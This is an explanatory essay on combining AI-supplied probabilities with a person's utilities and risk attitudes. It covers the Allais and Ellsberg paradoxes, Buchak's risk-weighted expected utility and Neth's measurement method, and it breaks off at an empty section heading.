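# Risk and ambiguity attitudes when beliefs come from an AI and values from a person

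## What does it mean to take beliefs from an AI and values from a person?

The belief-value split is a proposal for how an AI system should advise or act for a person when outcomes are uncertain. The AI supplies the probabilities, because it can draw on far more evidence than any one person could read. The person, known as the principal, supplies the utilities, which are numbers representing how much they value each possible outcome. A formula combines the probabilities and utilities to pick an option.

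The idea is most familiar in medicine. *AI can't answer this crucial question for patients* (2026), a newspaper commentary in The Star, argues that an AI can work out the odds but not what those odds mean to a particular patient. It lists things the AI does not know about the patient, including goals, fears, obligations and "tolerance for risk". Tolerance for risk differs from the other items because it is neither a probability nor obviously a value that the patient places on any outcome.

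Doctors separated beliefs from values in a similar way long before they had AI. *Medical Artificial Intelligence and Human Values* (Yu, Healey and colleagues, 2024) describes medical decision analysis as listing the possible decisions and outcomes, estimating a probability for each outcome, and only then applying the patient's utilities. The paper gives the example of a fairly short 14-year-old boy who might take growth hormone. His doctor may weigh two years of daily injections and some rare side effects against little or no extra height. The boy may think even a chance of two extra centimeters is worth it. They can agree on every probability and still disagree about the treatment because they value the outcomes differently.

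McNeil, Weichselbaum and Pauker (1978) showed how much a patient's values can affect which treatment is best. They interviewed patients with operable lung cancer. Surgery may offer better five-year survival than radiotherapy, but it carries an immediate risk of death, to which the patients were quite averse. When the researchers combined these attitudes with the survival data, radiotherapy came out as the better plan for several of the patients. If an AI's forecast replaced the survival data, the beliefs would come from the AI and the values from the patient.

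### How the calculation works

A patient with a damaged knee can live with it or have an operation that will either restore the knee or leave it worse. The patient assigns a utility of 1 to a restored knee, 0 to a worse knee and 0.7 to the present knee, and thinks the operation has a 60 percent chance of success. The operation's expected utility, which is the probability-weighted average of the utilities of its outcomes, is then 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.6. That is less than 0.7, so the patient should decline the operation. An AI with records of many similar knees estimates the chance of success at 80 percent. Using this estimate raises the expected utility to 0.8, so the patient should now have the operation, although the patient's values have not changed.

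This replacement of the principal's probabilities by the AI's, with everything else about the principal held fixed, is substitution. In the general case there are several possible states of the world, and an act leads to some outcome in each of them. For an act *a* and states *s₁* to *sₙ*, substitution gives

EU(*a*) = P(*s₁*) · u(*a* in *s₁*) + … + P(*sₙ*) · u(*a* in *sₙ*)

where P comes from the AI and u from the principal.

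If the principal maximizes expected utility, combining the AI's probabilities with the principal's utilities always yields a definite recommendation. Each option has a single expected utility, and the AI recommends the option with the highest. If options tie, they are equally good. Multiplying all the utilities by a positive number and adding a constant does not change the ranking, because the probabilities sum to one and so every expected utility changes in the same way.

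A theorem also supports the idea that beliefs and values are separate. The statistician Leonard Savage proved in 1954 that if a person's preferences among acts obey certain axioms, the person acts as if maximizing expected utility. In a review with the same title as Lara Buchak's book *Risk and Rationality*, Ahmed explains that those preferences determine the probabilities completely and the utilities up to a change of scale. So it makes sense to replace the probabilities with better ones.

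But expected utility theory has a third component besides probability and utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) calls it the "aggregation norm", the rule that the value of an option is its expected utility. The theory gives everyone the same rule, so neither the AI nor the person has to supply it. Taking beliefs from an AI and values from a person is therefore a complete proposal only if everyone shares this rule.

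### Where expected utility theory puts the dislike of risk

Expected utility theory allows for cautious people. A person's certainty equivalent for a gamble is the sure payment they find exactly as good as the gamble. Suppose a principal's utility for money is its square root, and a venture pays either £10,000 or nothing. At even odds, the venture's expected utility is 0.5 × 100 = 50, which is the utility of a sure £2,500. This certainty equivalent is half the average payout of £5,000. If the AI reports an 80 percent chance of success, the certainty equivalent rises to £6,400, which is still below the new average payout of £8,000.

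All of that caution comes from the shape of the square root function, which flattens as the sums grow, so each extra pound adds less utility than the one before. The expected utility formula adds no further caution. As Stefánsson points out in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*, an expected utility maximizer is indifferent between a gamble with an expected utility of *x* and a sure outcome with a utility of *x*. The theory can represent different attitudes to risk only by changing the shape of the utility function.

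People may be cautious for reasons that a flattening utility curve doesn't describe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two coffee drinkers who would each rather have one cup than a coin flip between none and two. One cannot tolerate a second cup. The other enjoys the second cup as much as the first, but wants a very large upside before giving up a guaranteed minimum. Expected utility theory has to give both drinkers the same sort of curve.

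This causes trouble for an AI that serves the second drinker. If the AI asks how much each cup is worth, the drinker will say that both are worth the same, and the AI will calculate that the coin flip is as good as the sure cup, though the drinker disagrees. If it instead infers the utilities from the drinker's choices, it will get this choice right, but only by falsely recording that the second cup is worth less. A common method of measuring utilities in medicine has the same problem. In the standard gamble, which Yu and colleagues describe, the patient compares a lesser state of health for certain with a gamble between normal health and death, and the interviewer changes the odds until the patient has no preference. A patient who simply hates gambling with their life will hold out for very good odds, so the method will give the lesser state of health a high utility.

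The curve also has implausible implications when it is used to explain caution about small sums. The economist Matthew Rabin considered someone who turns down a coin flip between losing $10 and gaining $11 because money has diminishing marginal utility. For them, a dollar at the top of this $21 range must be worth at most 10/11 as much as a dollar at the bottom. If they would still refuse the bet when $21 richer, the value of a dollar falls by that factor again, and so on. After fifty such steps, or $1,050, a dollar is worth less than a hundredth of what it was. Stefánsson reports that an expected utility maximizer who always refuses a coin flip between losing $100 and winning $105 must also refuse one between losing $2,000 and winning any amount at all. Many people would refuse the smaller bet but readily accept the larger one if the prize were large enough, so the curve cannot explain all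 of their caution.

### Allais's lotteries

In these cases a curve can at least reproduce each choice on its own. In 1952–53, the French economist Maurice Allais presented a pair of ordinary choices for which no single curve reproduces both. *The Allais paradox* (Mongin, 2019) gives the original payoffs in millions of francs. The choices are easiest to follow as a draw from a hundred numbered tickets.

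| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safe | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Nearly safe | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| Modest long shot | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| Big long shot | 0 | 500 | 0 |

Many people prefer Safe to Nearly safe, and also prefer Big long shot to Modest long shot. If they maximize expected utility, these preferences require

- u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.89 u(100) + 0.01 u(0), so 0.11 u(100) > 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0)
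- 0.10 u(500) + 0.90 u(0) > 0.11 u(100) + 0.89 u(0), so 0.10 u(500) + 0.01 u(0) > 0.11 u(100)

The two lines contradict each other, whatever the three utilities are.

The conflict comes from tickets 12–100. Safe and Nearly safe pay the same on those tickets, and so do the two long shots. Expected utility theory therefore ignores them, because under its independence axiom, whatever two options have in common should not affect the choice between them. For many people, it does. When those tickets pay 100 million, Safe guarantees a prize, and giving up that guarantee by accepting one losing ticket in a hundred seems like a bad trade. When those tickets pay nothing, the principal will probably win nothing either way, and one more losing ticket matters little compared with a prize five times as large.

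Everyone can count the tickets, so the AI's probabilities are no better than the principal's, but it can still give the wrong advice. If it learns the principal's utilities from the choice of Safe, then by the first inequality it must recommend Modest long shot, which the principal does not want. If it learns them from the choice of Big long shot, it will tell the principal to give up a guaranteed 100 million francs.

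Allais thought that very prudent people choose this way and are entitled to, which counts against treating the principal's choice as a mistake that the AI should correct. Mongin argues from the historical record that Allais meant his example as a claim about the "rational man", and that economists began to treat it mainly as evidence of how people actually behave only in the late 1970s.

### Ellsberg's urn

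The other classic pattern concerns beliefs. *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (Ellsberg, 1961) discusses situations in which many reasonable people neither follow Savage's axioms nor wish to. In its best-known example, someone will draw one ball at random from an urn that holds 30 red balls and 60 black or yellow balls in an undisclosed proportion.

| Bet | Red (30 balls) | Black | Yellow |
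| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| On red | $100 | $0 | $0 |
| On black | $0 | $100 | $0 |
| On red or yellow | $100 | $0 | $100 |
| On black or yellow | $0 | $100 | $100 |

A very frequent response is to prefer the bet on red to the bet on black, and the bet on black or yellow to the bet on red or yellow. For an expected utility maximizer who would rather have $100 than nothing, that means

- P(red) > P(black)
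- P(black) + P(yellow) > P(red) + P(yellow), so P(black) > P(red)

which is again a contradiction. Utilities have dropped out altogether, so no curve can help. Allais's choices fit no utilities, given the probabilities everyone accepts. Ellsberg's fit no probabilities, given any sensible utilities. A proposal to replace the principal's probabilities thus meets a principal who, to judge by these choices, has no definite probability for black to replace.

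People explain that they know the chance of red is one in three, whereas the chance of black could be anything from zero to two in three. The bet on black or yellow likewise has a known chance of two in three. Ellsberg found the same preference with two urns, one holding 50 red and 50 black balls and the other holding 100 balls in an unknown mix. Most people cared little which color they bet on but preferred to draw from the urn with the known mix. They were only somewhat less reluctant to draw from the other urn after seeing an evenly split sample of two or four balls from it. Ellsberg made clear that these were informal inquiries rather than controlled experiments. He also reported that a number of sophisticated people, including Savage, thought their choices over in the light of the axioms and decided to keep them.

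Economists use *risk* for situations in which a person knows the probabilities, or can reasonably act as if they did. Stefánsson gives the example of a patient who learns that a million relevantly similar people have had an operation and that it succeeded for 99 percent of them. *Ambiguity* is uncertainty about which probabilities are right. Ellsberg called it "a third dimension of the problem of choice", alongside how desirable and how likely the outcomes are. Ambiguity depends on how much information there is, how reliable it is and whether it is consistent. For example, the chance that a drug will work is ambiguous if the drug has had only one small trial, or if two large trials of it disagree.

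Someone can have an attitude to risk, which is how they respond to the spread of outcomes when they know the probabilities, and a separate attitude to ambiguity, which is how they respond to not knowing them. Allais's choices involve only risk. In Ellsberg's urn the prizes stay the same, and people are bothered by not knowing how many balls are black.

An AI might remove the problem by removing the ambiguity. If it has reliable evidence that there are 20 black balls and 40 yellow ones, the chance of black is two in nine, so red is a better bet than black, and red or yellow is a better bet than black or yellow. A principal who dislikes ambiguity has no reason to reject these rankings. But suppose the AI has no such evidence and reports one in three as its best estimate of the chance of black. Using that estimate as the principal's belief makes the bets on red and black equally good. The principal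 may still prefer red, and may object that the AI has only estimated the number of black balls.

### What formal work on delegation assumes

Economists and philosophers have built theories for choosers who are sensitive to risk and for those who are sensitive to ambiguity. In rank-dependent theories, an outcome's weight can depend on where it ranks among the possible outcomes. Models of ambiguity often use a set of probability functions instead of a single one. Formal work on when to hand decisions to an AI still mostly doesn't use these theories.

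In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask when a principal should let an AI decide, given doubts about both its accuracy and its values. If the AI shares the principal's values, the principal should be willing to delegate every decision if and only if they totally trust the AI. Total trust means that whenever the principal learns that the AI expects some quantity to be at least *t*, the principal also expects it to be at least *t*. If the AI's values may differ, the principal should be willing to delegate every decision only if the AI is almost perfectly aligned. Delegating a particular kind of decision to a less well aligned AI can still make sense if the AI is accurate enough or has better options available.

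These results assume that both the principal and the AI are "Bayesian expected utility maximizers". Herrmann and colleagues concede that this rarely holds in practice, but give two reasons for assuming it. First, it provides a normative benchmark that real people can use as an anchor. Second, it gives a lower bound on the difficulty of justifying broad delegation. If broad delegation is hard to justify between two transparent and rational parties, it will be harder still with an opaque AI.

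The lower-bound argument is a fair defense of the pessimistic result about delegating everything, but a weaker defense of the optimistic one. The case for delegating to a capable but misaligned AI is that its good decisions outweigh its bad ones on average. A principal with the same beliefs and utilities who gives extra weight to the worst outcomes could still refuse to delegate. The benchmark also assumes that a rational principal maximizes expected utility, which Allais denied.

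The paper's framework leaves little room for attitudes to risk, because it can represent them only through the shape of an agent's utility function. In the paper's one example about them, Alice can open a box that is equally likely to contain −400, 25, 100 or 225. She values money linearly, so the box is worth −12.5 to her on average and she leaves it shut. Her agent Bob has what the paper calls a risk-averse utility function, which takes the square root of the size of each gain or loss and keeps its sign. This function does not make him cautious here, because it shrinks the loss of 400 to −20. His average before he learns anything more is +2.5, so he would open the box.

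Herrmann and colleagues leave non-Bayesian agents to future work. *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026), which studies how language models choose, adds a third quantity to beliefs and utilities. This quantity measures how reliably a model picks the option with the highest expected utility, not its attitude to risk. The paper acknowledges that rank-dependent and ambiguity-averse theories would account for the same choices differently.

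Suppose a principal takes the safe 100 million francs, then the long shot at the bigger prize, and also bets on red. Do the AI's beliefs and the principal's own values still determine what the principal should do? If the answer depends on an attitude that is in neither the probabilities nor the utilities, should the principal, the company that developed the AI, or the AI decide what that attitude is?

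## If a person weights probabilities by rank, can an AI's probabilities be plugged in?

An AI's probabilities can be plugged in if the AI also has the person's way of weighting probabilities and doesn't change it. In a rank-dependent theory, the person supplies utilities and a risk function, which describes this weighting, and the AI's probabilities replace the person's own in the formula. If the AI treats the risk function as a belief or as part of the utilities, it can still calculate an answer, but the answer may be wrong.

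### How economists came to weight ranks

Psychologists were the first to explain risky choices by weighting probabilities. Their formula replaced each probability p in expected utility with a weight w(p). *The History of Prospect Theory for Risk and Its Future for Ambiguity* (Wakker, 2025) reports that after a leading economics journal published a version by Handa in 1977, ten readers sent in comments pointing out that it violates stochastic dominance, the principle that one option is better than another if it gives at least as good a chance of reaching every level of outcome and a better chance of reaching some level.

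For example, suppose w(p) = p² and utility is the number of pounds. A sure £100 is worth 100. An option that pays £100 if a fair coin lands heads and £101 if it lands tails is at least as good whatever happens, but the formula values it at only 0.25 × 100 + 0.25 × 101 = 50.25. This is because splitting one outcome into two nearly identical ones reduces the total weight from 1 to 0.5.

One of the ten readers was John Quiggin, then a master's student in Australia. The journal did not print his comment, but he had also found a remedy, published in 1982, which was to apply the function to the probability of getting an outcome *or anything better*. In the example, getting £100 or more is certain and has a weight of 1. The extra pound has a half chance and a weight of 0.25, so the option is worth £100.25.

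Hardly anyone noticed the idea at first. Menahem Yaari rediscovered it in 1987, in a theory where utility is linear in money and the weighting accounts for all of a person's caution. In 1992, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman built it into prospect theory, their account of how people actually choose. Lara Buchak used the same mathematics in a 2013 book to argue that it can be rational to choose this way.

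Quiggin's theory takes probabilities as given. A related theory, Choquet expected utility, attaches weights directly to events, without probabilities. In *Risk and Tradeoffs*, Buchak objects that each theory has only one subjective ingredient behind an outcome's weight, so neither can distinguish what a person believes from how much weight they give it. Her own theory, risk-weighted expected utility (REU), uses both a subjective probability and a risk function r that applies to it, so an AI's probability can replace the person's while the person's r stays the same.

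### The REU formula

The calculation starts with the utility of the worst outcome, which the principal is sure to get at least. It then adds each possible improvement, multiplied by r of the probability of getting at least that much. If *x₁* is the worst outcome and *xₙ* the best,

REU = u(*x₁*) + r(P(*x₂* or better)) · [u(*x₂*) − u(*x₁*)] + … + r(P(*xₙ*)) · [u(*xₙ*) − u(*xₙ₋₁*)]

Buchak describes a gamble that pays $1 with probability ½, $2 with probability ¼ and $4 with probability ¼. The first dollar is certain. There is a ½ chance of at least one dollar more, and a ¼ chance of two dollars beyond that. If utility is linear in money, the expected utility is 1 + ½ × 1 + ¼ × 2 = 2. For someone whose risk function is r(p) = p², the gamble is worth 1 + ¼ × 1 + 1/16 × 2 = 1.375.

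The function r never decreases, with r(0) = 0 and r(1) = 1. If r(p) = p, the formula is expected utility. A convex r, which gets steeper as p rises, makes a person cautious because it shrinks the weight on every improvement that isn't certain. In the extreme case, r is zero for every probability below 1, and the person considers only the worst outcome. A concave r, such as the square root of p, makes a person adventurous.

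For Buchak, r describes how willing someone is to accept a lower guaranteed minimum for a chance of a better outcome. She holds that it is neither a belief about how likely things are to go well nor a desire for more or less risk.

### Allais's choices under the formula

Allais's four lotteries, with prizes in millions of francs and u(0) set to zero, now have these values:

- Safe: u(100)
- Nearly safe: r(0.99) · u(100) + r(0.10) · [u(500) − u(100)]
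- Modest long shot: r(0.11) · u(100)
- Big long shot: r(0.10) · u(500)

With r(p) = p², a principal prefers Safe to Nearly safe if the big prize is less than 2.99 times as good as the small one, and Big long shot to Modest long shot if it is more than 1.21 times as good. So a principal who finds 500 million twice as good as 100 million chooses Safe and Big long shot, a pair of choices that no expected utility maximizer can make. A principal with linear utility finds 500 million five times as good and chooses Nearly safe, which is worth 102.01 to them against 100 for Safe. To make both choices with this risk function, a principal therefore also needs a curved utility function.

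More generally, Buchak shows that the two preferences fit together only if

r(0.11) − r(0.10) < 1 − r(0.99)

Each side is the weight of one ticket in a hundred. The ticket raises a 10 percent chance to 11 percent on the left and a 99 percent chance to 100 percent on the right. In expected utility theory both sides equal 0.01, so the condition fails. With r(p) = p², the left side is 0.0021 and the right side is 0.0199, so the ticket has more than nine times as much weight when it makes the outcome certain.

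### Plugging in the AI's number

Suppose a principal has linear utility and weights a probability p of the better outcome by r(p) = p². They value a 0.5 chance of 100, and otherwise nothing, at 0.25 × 100 = 25. If an AI with better evidence puts the chance at 0.7, substituting that probability raises the gamble's value to 0.49 × 100 = 49. The principal should then take any sure sum above 49 over the gamble.

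If the AI has seen only that the principal priced the first gamble at 25, it has to guess why and may guess wrong. The table compares the correct explanation with two wrong ones that fit the price equally well.

| How the AI explains the price of 25 | 100 with chance 0.7, otherwise 0 | 100 with chance 0.7, otherwise 50 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk function p² (correct) | 49 | 74.5 |
| A belief that the chance was 0.25 | 70 | 85 |
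| Square-root utility | 49 | 83.2 |

In the second row, the 0.25 is the principal's probability of 0.5 after weighting by r. The AI assumes that the principal maximizes expected utility, so it treats the 0.25 as a pessimistic belief about winning and replaces it with 0.7, which values the gamble at 70. This removes the effect of the principal's caution along with the supposed mistake, and the AI turns down a sure 60 for a gamble worth 49 to the principal. An AI that expects people to be badly informed could easily make this error. It could have caught it by asking the principal to price the opposite bet, which pays 100 if the first one loses. That price would also have been 25, and the probabilities of winning and losing can't both be 0.25 because they must add up to 1.

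The square-root reading is harder to detect because it gives the right answer, 49, and does the same for every bet that pays either one prize or nothing. A chance *p* of 100 has an expected utility of 10*p*, and the sure sum with that utility is 100*p*², which is also what the risk function gives.

The error appears only when the principal is sure of getting something. For "100 with chance 0.7, otherwise 50", the principal starts from the guaranteed 50 and adds 0.49 × 50, which makes 74.5. The AI averages the square roots, 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 7.07 = 9.12, and squares the result to get about 83.2. It would therefore refuse a sure 80, which the principal prefers to the gamble. The principal's risk function discounts the extra 50 just as heavily when another 50 is guaranteed, but the square-root curve is much straighter between 50 and 100 than between 0 and 50, so it implies much less caution.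 No other utility curve for money can repair this, because the price of the coin flip and the way that price changes with the AI's probability already fix the curve. A repair would require outcomes to include more than money, such as the regret of having passed up a sure thing.

### When the three parts are unique

Buchak proves that if a person's preferences satisfy seven axioms, there is exactly one probability function and exactly one risk function for which they maximize REU, and their utilities are fixed up to a change of scale. So although several explanations fit a single price, within her theory only one fits everything the principal might choose. This makes a three-part split well defined, with the probabilities coming from the AI and the utilities and risk function from the principal.

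The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy identifies the two axioms that separate belief from attitude. One of them, Strong Comparative Probability, fixes the probabilities. If two events can't both happen, and a person would rather get the better of two prizes on the first event and the worse on the second than the reverse, they must have the same preference for any other pair of prizes, whatever they would get if neither event happened. This preference then shows which event they think is more likely. The axiom rules out someone who thinks an event is less likely merely because it would be good for them.

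Comonotonic Tradeoff Consistency determines the risk function. Under expected utility theory, if a gain in one event makes up for a loss in another, it must do so wherever the exchange occurs. Buchak requires this only among gambles that rank the events in the same order. For the principal with r(p) = p², a coin flip paying 0 on heads and 200 on tails is worth 50, as is one paying 10 on heads and 170 on tails. An extra 10 on heads therefore makes up for losing 30 on tails, as long as heads is the worse side. If heads instead pays 100 and tails pays 80, the flip is worth 85, and the same exchange lowers its value to 65. The exchange no longer balances because the loss now falls on the worse side, even though the coin is still fair and money is still worth the same to the principal.

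The other axioms are mostly familiar from expected utility theory, and some are demanding. The person must have a preference, or be indifferent, between any two acts, including acts that nobody will ever offer them. There must always be an outcome of the right value to balance two gambles, and it must be possible to divide events into ever smaller ones. Briggs, reviewing Buchak's book for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, complains that the theorem needs an implausibly rich set of acts and can't represent an act that affects which state of the world comes about. Savage's theorem for expected utility has the same weaknesses, so they count no more against REU than against expected utility theory. But they do mean that a real person's choices will usually fit more than one risk function.

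The theorem also assumes that the person applies the same risk function, r, to every kind of uncertainty. If they weight a 0.7 chance on a roulette wheel differently from a 0.7 chance estimated by an AI, there is no single r to hold fixed when we plug in the AI's probabilities.

### Measuring the attitude first and the belief second

Buchak's theorem guarantees that the three functions exist but doesn't explain how to find them. The philosopher Frank Ramsey had suggested in the 1920s that bets could measure beliefs. The method looks for a sure outcome *m* that the person finds exactly as good as a bet that pays a better outcome *b* if event E happens and a worse outcome *w* if it doesn't. For an expected utility maximizer whose utilities are known,

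P(E) = [u(*m*) − u(*w*)] / [u(*b*) − u(*w*)]

As Neth (2019), in *Measuring Belief and Risk Attitude*, points out, the same ratio for an REU maximizer equals r(P(E)), which mixes belief with attitude. Neth's character Bob knows that a coin is fair but will pay only 10 cents for a bet that pays a dollar on heads. Ramsey's method would report that Bob thinks heads has a one in ten chance. Neth separates the two with fair lotteries:

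1. Find a lottery with *n* tickets that the person considers fair. The test is whether they care which ticket carries the prize. Someone who dislikes risk has no reason to care, because the risk is the same wherever the prize goes, so indifference means that they think all the tickets equally likely to win.
2. Put the prize on *k* of the tickets. The person's probability of winning is now *k*/*n*, and the sure outcome that they find equally good gives r(*k*/*n*) by Ramsey's ratio.
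3. Repeat for other fractions. Because r is continuous, its values at the fractions determine all of its other values.
4. To measure a belief about something else, such as rain, find r(P(rain)) from a bet and apply r backwards. If the principal with r(p) = p² values "100 if it rains" at 36, then r(P(rain)) is 0.36 and they think the chance of rain is 0.6.

An AI that will supply its own probabilities needs only the first three steps. It can carry them out with lottery tickets, about which it knows no more than the principal does. The fourth step matters if the AI has to learn from a record of real decisions, where the principal's caution and mistaken beliefs both affected every choice.

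Neth's method assumes that the person is an REU maximizer, that their utilities are already known, and that there are outcomes of suitable value and fair lotteries of every size. Finding all of r takes infinitely many steps, so experimenters measure only some points on it. Kuilen and Wakker (2011), in *The Midweight Method to Measure Attitudes Toward Risk and Ambiguity*, find midpoints on the scale of weights without assuming a particular formula for the function.

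Most people's risk functions probably don't look like p². *Meta-Analysis of Risk-Taking Propensities* (Imai, Nunnari and colleagues, 2025) combined 812 estimates from 166 papers, covering about 52,000 people in 69 countries. On average, people responded too weakly to differences in probability, with little sign of general pessimism or optimism. In two common formulas, the average estimates give a 5 percent chance a weight of about 12 percent, and a 70 percent chance a weight of a little over 60 percent. The AI's probability goes into the REU formula the same way whatever the shape of r. The estimates also depended on how the experimenters asked the questions, which is a more serious problem for the split, because an AI might measure a somewhat different r for the same person with different questions.

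It may not be right to preserve everything in r either. In *Measuring Probabilistic Risk Attitudes*, Nascimento, Ng and Gonzalez (2025) separate how attractive people find a chance from how well they discriminate between chances. If a principal gives 0.6 and 0.7 nearly the same weight only because they can't tell the two apart, it is less clear that an AI serves the principal by holding that part of r fixed.

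### What the AI has to report

A sure 70 and a 0.7 chance of 100 have the same expected value, but the principal in the example values them at 70 and 49. An AI therefore has to report the probability of every outcome that matters to the principal, not just an average for each option. The risk function r can weight those outcomes only after the principal's utilities have ranked them.

The AI also can't value parts of an option separately and average the results. Suppose its 0.7 comes from two equally likely scenarios, in which the chances of winning are 0.9 and 0.5. An expected utility maximizer would value the gamble at 90 and 50 in these scenarios, which average to the correct 70. For the principal with r(p) = p², the AI has to average the probabilities first and then apply r once, which gives 49. Valuing the scenarios separately gives 81 and 25. Averaging these gives 53, which is too high,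 and treating them as the prizes in a coin flip and applying r again gives 25 + 0.25 × 56 = 39, which is too low. If separate programs analyze the scenarios, they need to pass on their probabilities instead of their valuations.

The AI has to report how the outcomes of separate gambles are related, as well as how likely each one is, because both affect what the gambles are worth together. Suppose the principal takes two gambles, each with a 0.7 chance of 100 and worth 49 by itself. If they are independent, there is a 0.91 chance of getting at least 100 and a 0.49 chance of getting 200, so the pair is worth 0.91² × 100 + 0.49² × 100, or about 106.8. If they always succeed or fail together, the pair is worth 98. In the most extreme case, a bet that pays 100 on heads and a bet that pays 100 on tails of the same toss are each worth 25 alone, but together they guarantee 100.

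Briggs considers it a drawback of REU that the value of an uncertain prospect doesn't break down into values for its parts that hold in every context. This is a practical problem for an AI adviser, which strictly should consider each option together with everything else the principal has at stake but will seldom know all of that.

### When one outcome outweighs everything else

Some people won't accept even a tiny chance of ruin for any prize. Buchak's formula can't represent their preferences if r has to increase continuously from 0 to 1. *Generalizations of risk-weighted expected utility* (Easwaran 2026) lets the weights run over other ranges. An infinite range allows new kinds of preference, but a finite one doesn't, because multiplying all the weights by the same factor leaves every comparison unchanged.

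The function r(p) = −log(1 − p) goes to infinity as p approaches 1. This puts infinite weight on the worst possible outcome, so an option with a better worst outcome always ranks higher. If two options have the same worst outcome, the finite weights on the other outcomes decide between them. This makes the rule more sensible than plain maximin, which compares only worst outcomes and so ranks getting nothing for certain equal to a half chance of 100 and otherwise nothing.

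An AI can still supply the probabilities for such a principal, but the recommendation can depend on whether it gives a disaster a probability of zero or one in a billion. The difference between 0.5 and 0.7 matters only between options with the same worst outcome. An AI that rounds tiny probabilities down to zero could therefore reverse the advice. Neth's method also stops working, because no sure sum matches a bet that pays 100 or nothing. The principal prefers the bet to a sure nothing, but prefers any sure gain to the bet. Easwaran finds that these preferences violate two of Buchak's axioms, so her theorem no longer guarantees a unique split.

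A principal might put infinite weight on both the worst and the best outcome. If one option has the better worst case and another has the better best case, the rule doesn't rank them, so the AI couldn't recommend one over the other even if its probabilities were perfectly accurate.

### A single belief without expected utility

Substitution needs the principal to have a single set of probabilities that the AI can replace, whatever the details of the REU formula. *A More Robust Definition of Subjective Probability* (Machina and Schmeidler, 1992) shows how to derive such probabilities from choices without assuming expected utility. A person whose choices reveal such probabilities is now called probabilistically sophisticated, and acts as if in two stages. They first use their beliefs to turn each act into a lottery, which is a list of outcomes and their probabilities. They then rank the lotteries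 in any way that respects stochastic dominance. An AI can take over the first stage and leave the ranking to the person.

As Buchak notes, this result doesn't determine how much a person values an outcome apart from the gambles it appears in. The person would have to supply a complete ranking of lotteries, which mixes their values with their attitude to risk. REU makes the stronger assumption that the ranking comes from a utility function and a risk function, which lets the AI measure both functions with a limited number of questions and use them to evaluate lotteries the person has never considered.

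Allais's choices are compatible with probabilistic sophistication, but Ellsberg's are not. In Ellsberg's urn, the preference between betting on red and betting on black reverses when the payoff on yellow changes, which violates Strong Comparative Probability.

In *Subjective Probabilities on "Small" Domains*, Kopylov (2003) responds to such cases by deriving probabilities only for a limited domain of risky events. In Ellsberg's urn, the natural candidates are "red", which has a known chance of one in three, and "black or yellow". For a bet on either event, an AI can substitute its probability as before. But people want an AI's help mainly with events like "black", whose chances they don't know.

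## Can the risk attitude be folded back into the person's utilities?

The risk attitude can be folded into the utilities, but only if the utilities depend on how likely each outcome was as well as on what the principal ends up with. The AI is meant to supply those likelihoods. If the utilities didn't have to depend on them, the risk function r would be one more of the principal's values, and an AI that learned those values properly would need nothing else.

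### Buchak's case for a third attitude

Buchak treats decision theory as an account of how to pursue one's ends. A person decides what they want and how much, and judges how likely each action is to bring it about. Buchak argues that these desires and judgments don't determine what the person should do. Suppose two people both want as much money as they can get, and agree on how much each sum is worth to them and on all the odds. One thinks the better way to pursue this aim is to take a small chance of a very high payoff, while the other would rather have a high chance of a moderate payoff. Neither can be sure of getting everything they want, and they have chosen different strategies for getting some of it.

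Expected utility theory prescribes the same risk function, r(p) = p, for everyone. Buchak thinks rationality doesn't require people to share a risk function, just as it doesn't require them to want the same things.

Buchak uses a common distinction between beliefs and desires to argue that r is a third kind of attitude. People try to make their beliefs fit the world, and they try to make the world fit their desires. In her view, r fits neither description and instead "measures how an agent structures the realization of his aims."

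Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, agree that r isn't a belief but argue that it is a desire by Buchak's own test. Their character Bob values money linearly, yet prefers a sure $5 to a gamble that pays $5 on average. He wants the world to be one where he holds the sure $5, and he tries to make it so by refusing bets and hedging the risks he already has.

Bob's behavior doesn't show whether he values his chances for their own sake. Buchak could reply that he wants the $5 more than the gamble only because of how he pursues money, just as people try to get train tickets only because they want to travel. A better test is whether Bob still cares what his chances were after he knows how things turned out. If he does, he seems to value them for their own sake; otherwise, his caution looks like a strategy.

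The risk attitude seems to be the principal's own whether or not it is a desire. If it is one, it belongs with their other desires. Buchak thinks it isn't, but she too leaves each person to decide what attitude to take to risk.

### Can a curved utility for money do the work?

The simplest way to do without r is to put all the caution into a curved utility function for money. Rabin's calibration theorem, an argument about small bets, already counts against this. Buchak cites a version that doesn't require the caution to hold at every level of wealth. Suppose an expected utility maximizer with diminishing marginal utility turns down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $105 whenever their lifetime wealth is below $350,000. At a wealth of $340,000, they must also turn down a coin flip between losing $4,000 and gaining $635,670.

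A risk function avoids this result. If utility is linear and r(0.5) is 0.48, the small bet is worth −$100 + 0.48 × $205 = −$1.60, so the person refuses it. But they will accept an even chance of losing $4,000 if the possible gain is more than about $4,333.

Armendt, in *On Risk and Rationality*, thinks the theorem is less damaging than it looks. A theory of rational choice describes one person at one time, whereas economists may need one curve to describe many people with different wealth. The theorem's premise is then about what that one person would now choose for themselves if they were much richer or poorer. Armendt says he might turn down a coin flip between losing $100 and gaining $110, but would take it if he had another $100,000. His preferences therefore don't satisfy the premise, and the absurd conclusion doesn't follow.

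This defense works only if caution fades quickly as wealth rises. Armendt's bet of $100 against $110 is ten times as big as Rabin's bet of $10 against $11. If a person with a curved utility function refused Rabin's bet at every level of wealth, an extra dollar would lose more than 99 percent of its value to them by the time they were $1,050 richer. With Armendt's bet, the same drop would happen over $10,500. To avoid it, the person has to start accepting Armendt's bet when they are a few thousand dollars richer, long before they have the extra $100,000 that he imagines.

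Even if curved utility can't explain the caution, r may not explain it either. Rabin suspected that people are cautious partly because they dislike losses more than they like gains of the same size. Bleichrodt, Doctor and colleagues (2020), in *Resolving Rabin's paradox*, ran experiments that traced the paradox to reference dependence, which means judging outcomes as gains or losses from some starting point. They found no contribution from probability weighting, which is what r describes. Armendt also points out that REU, unlike prospect theory, can't treat gains and losses differently. Allais's choices, in which nobody can lose money, are therefore better evidence for r than Rabin's bets.

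### Pettigrew's redescription

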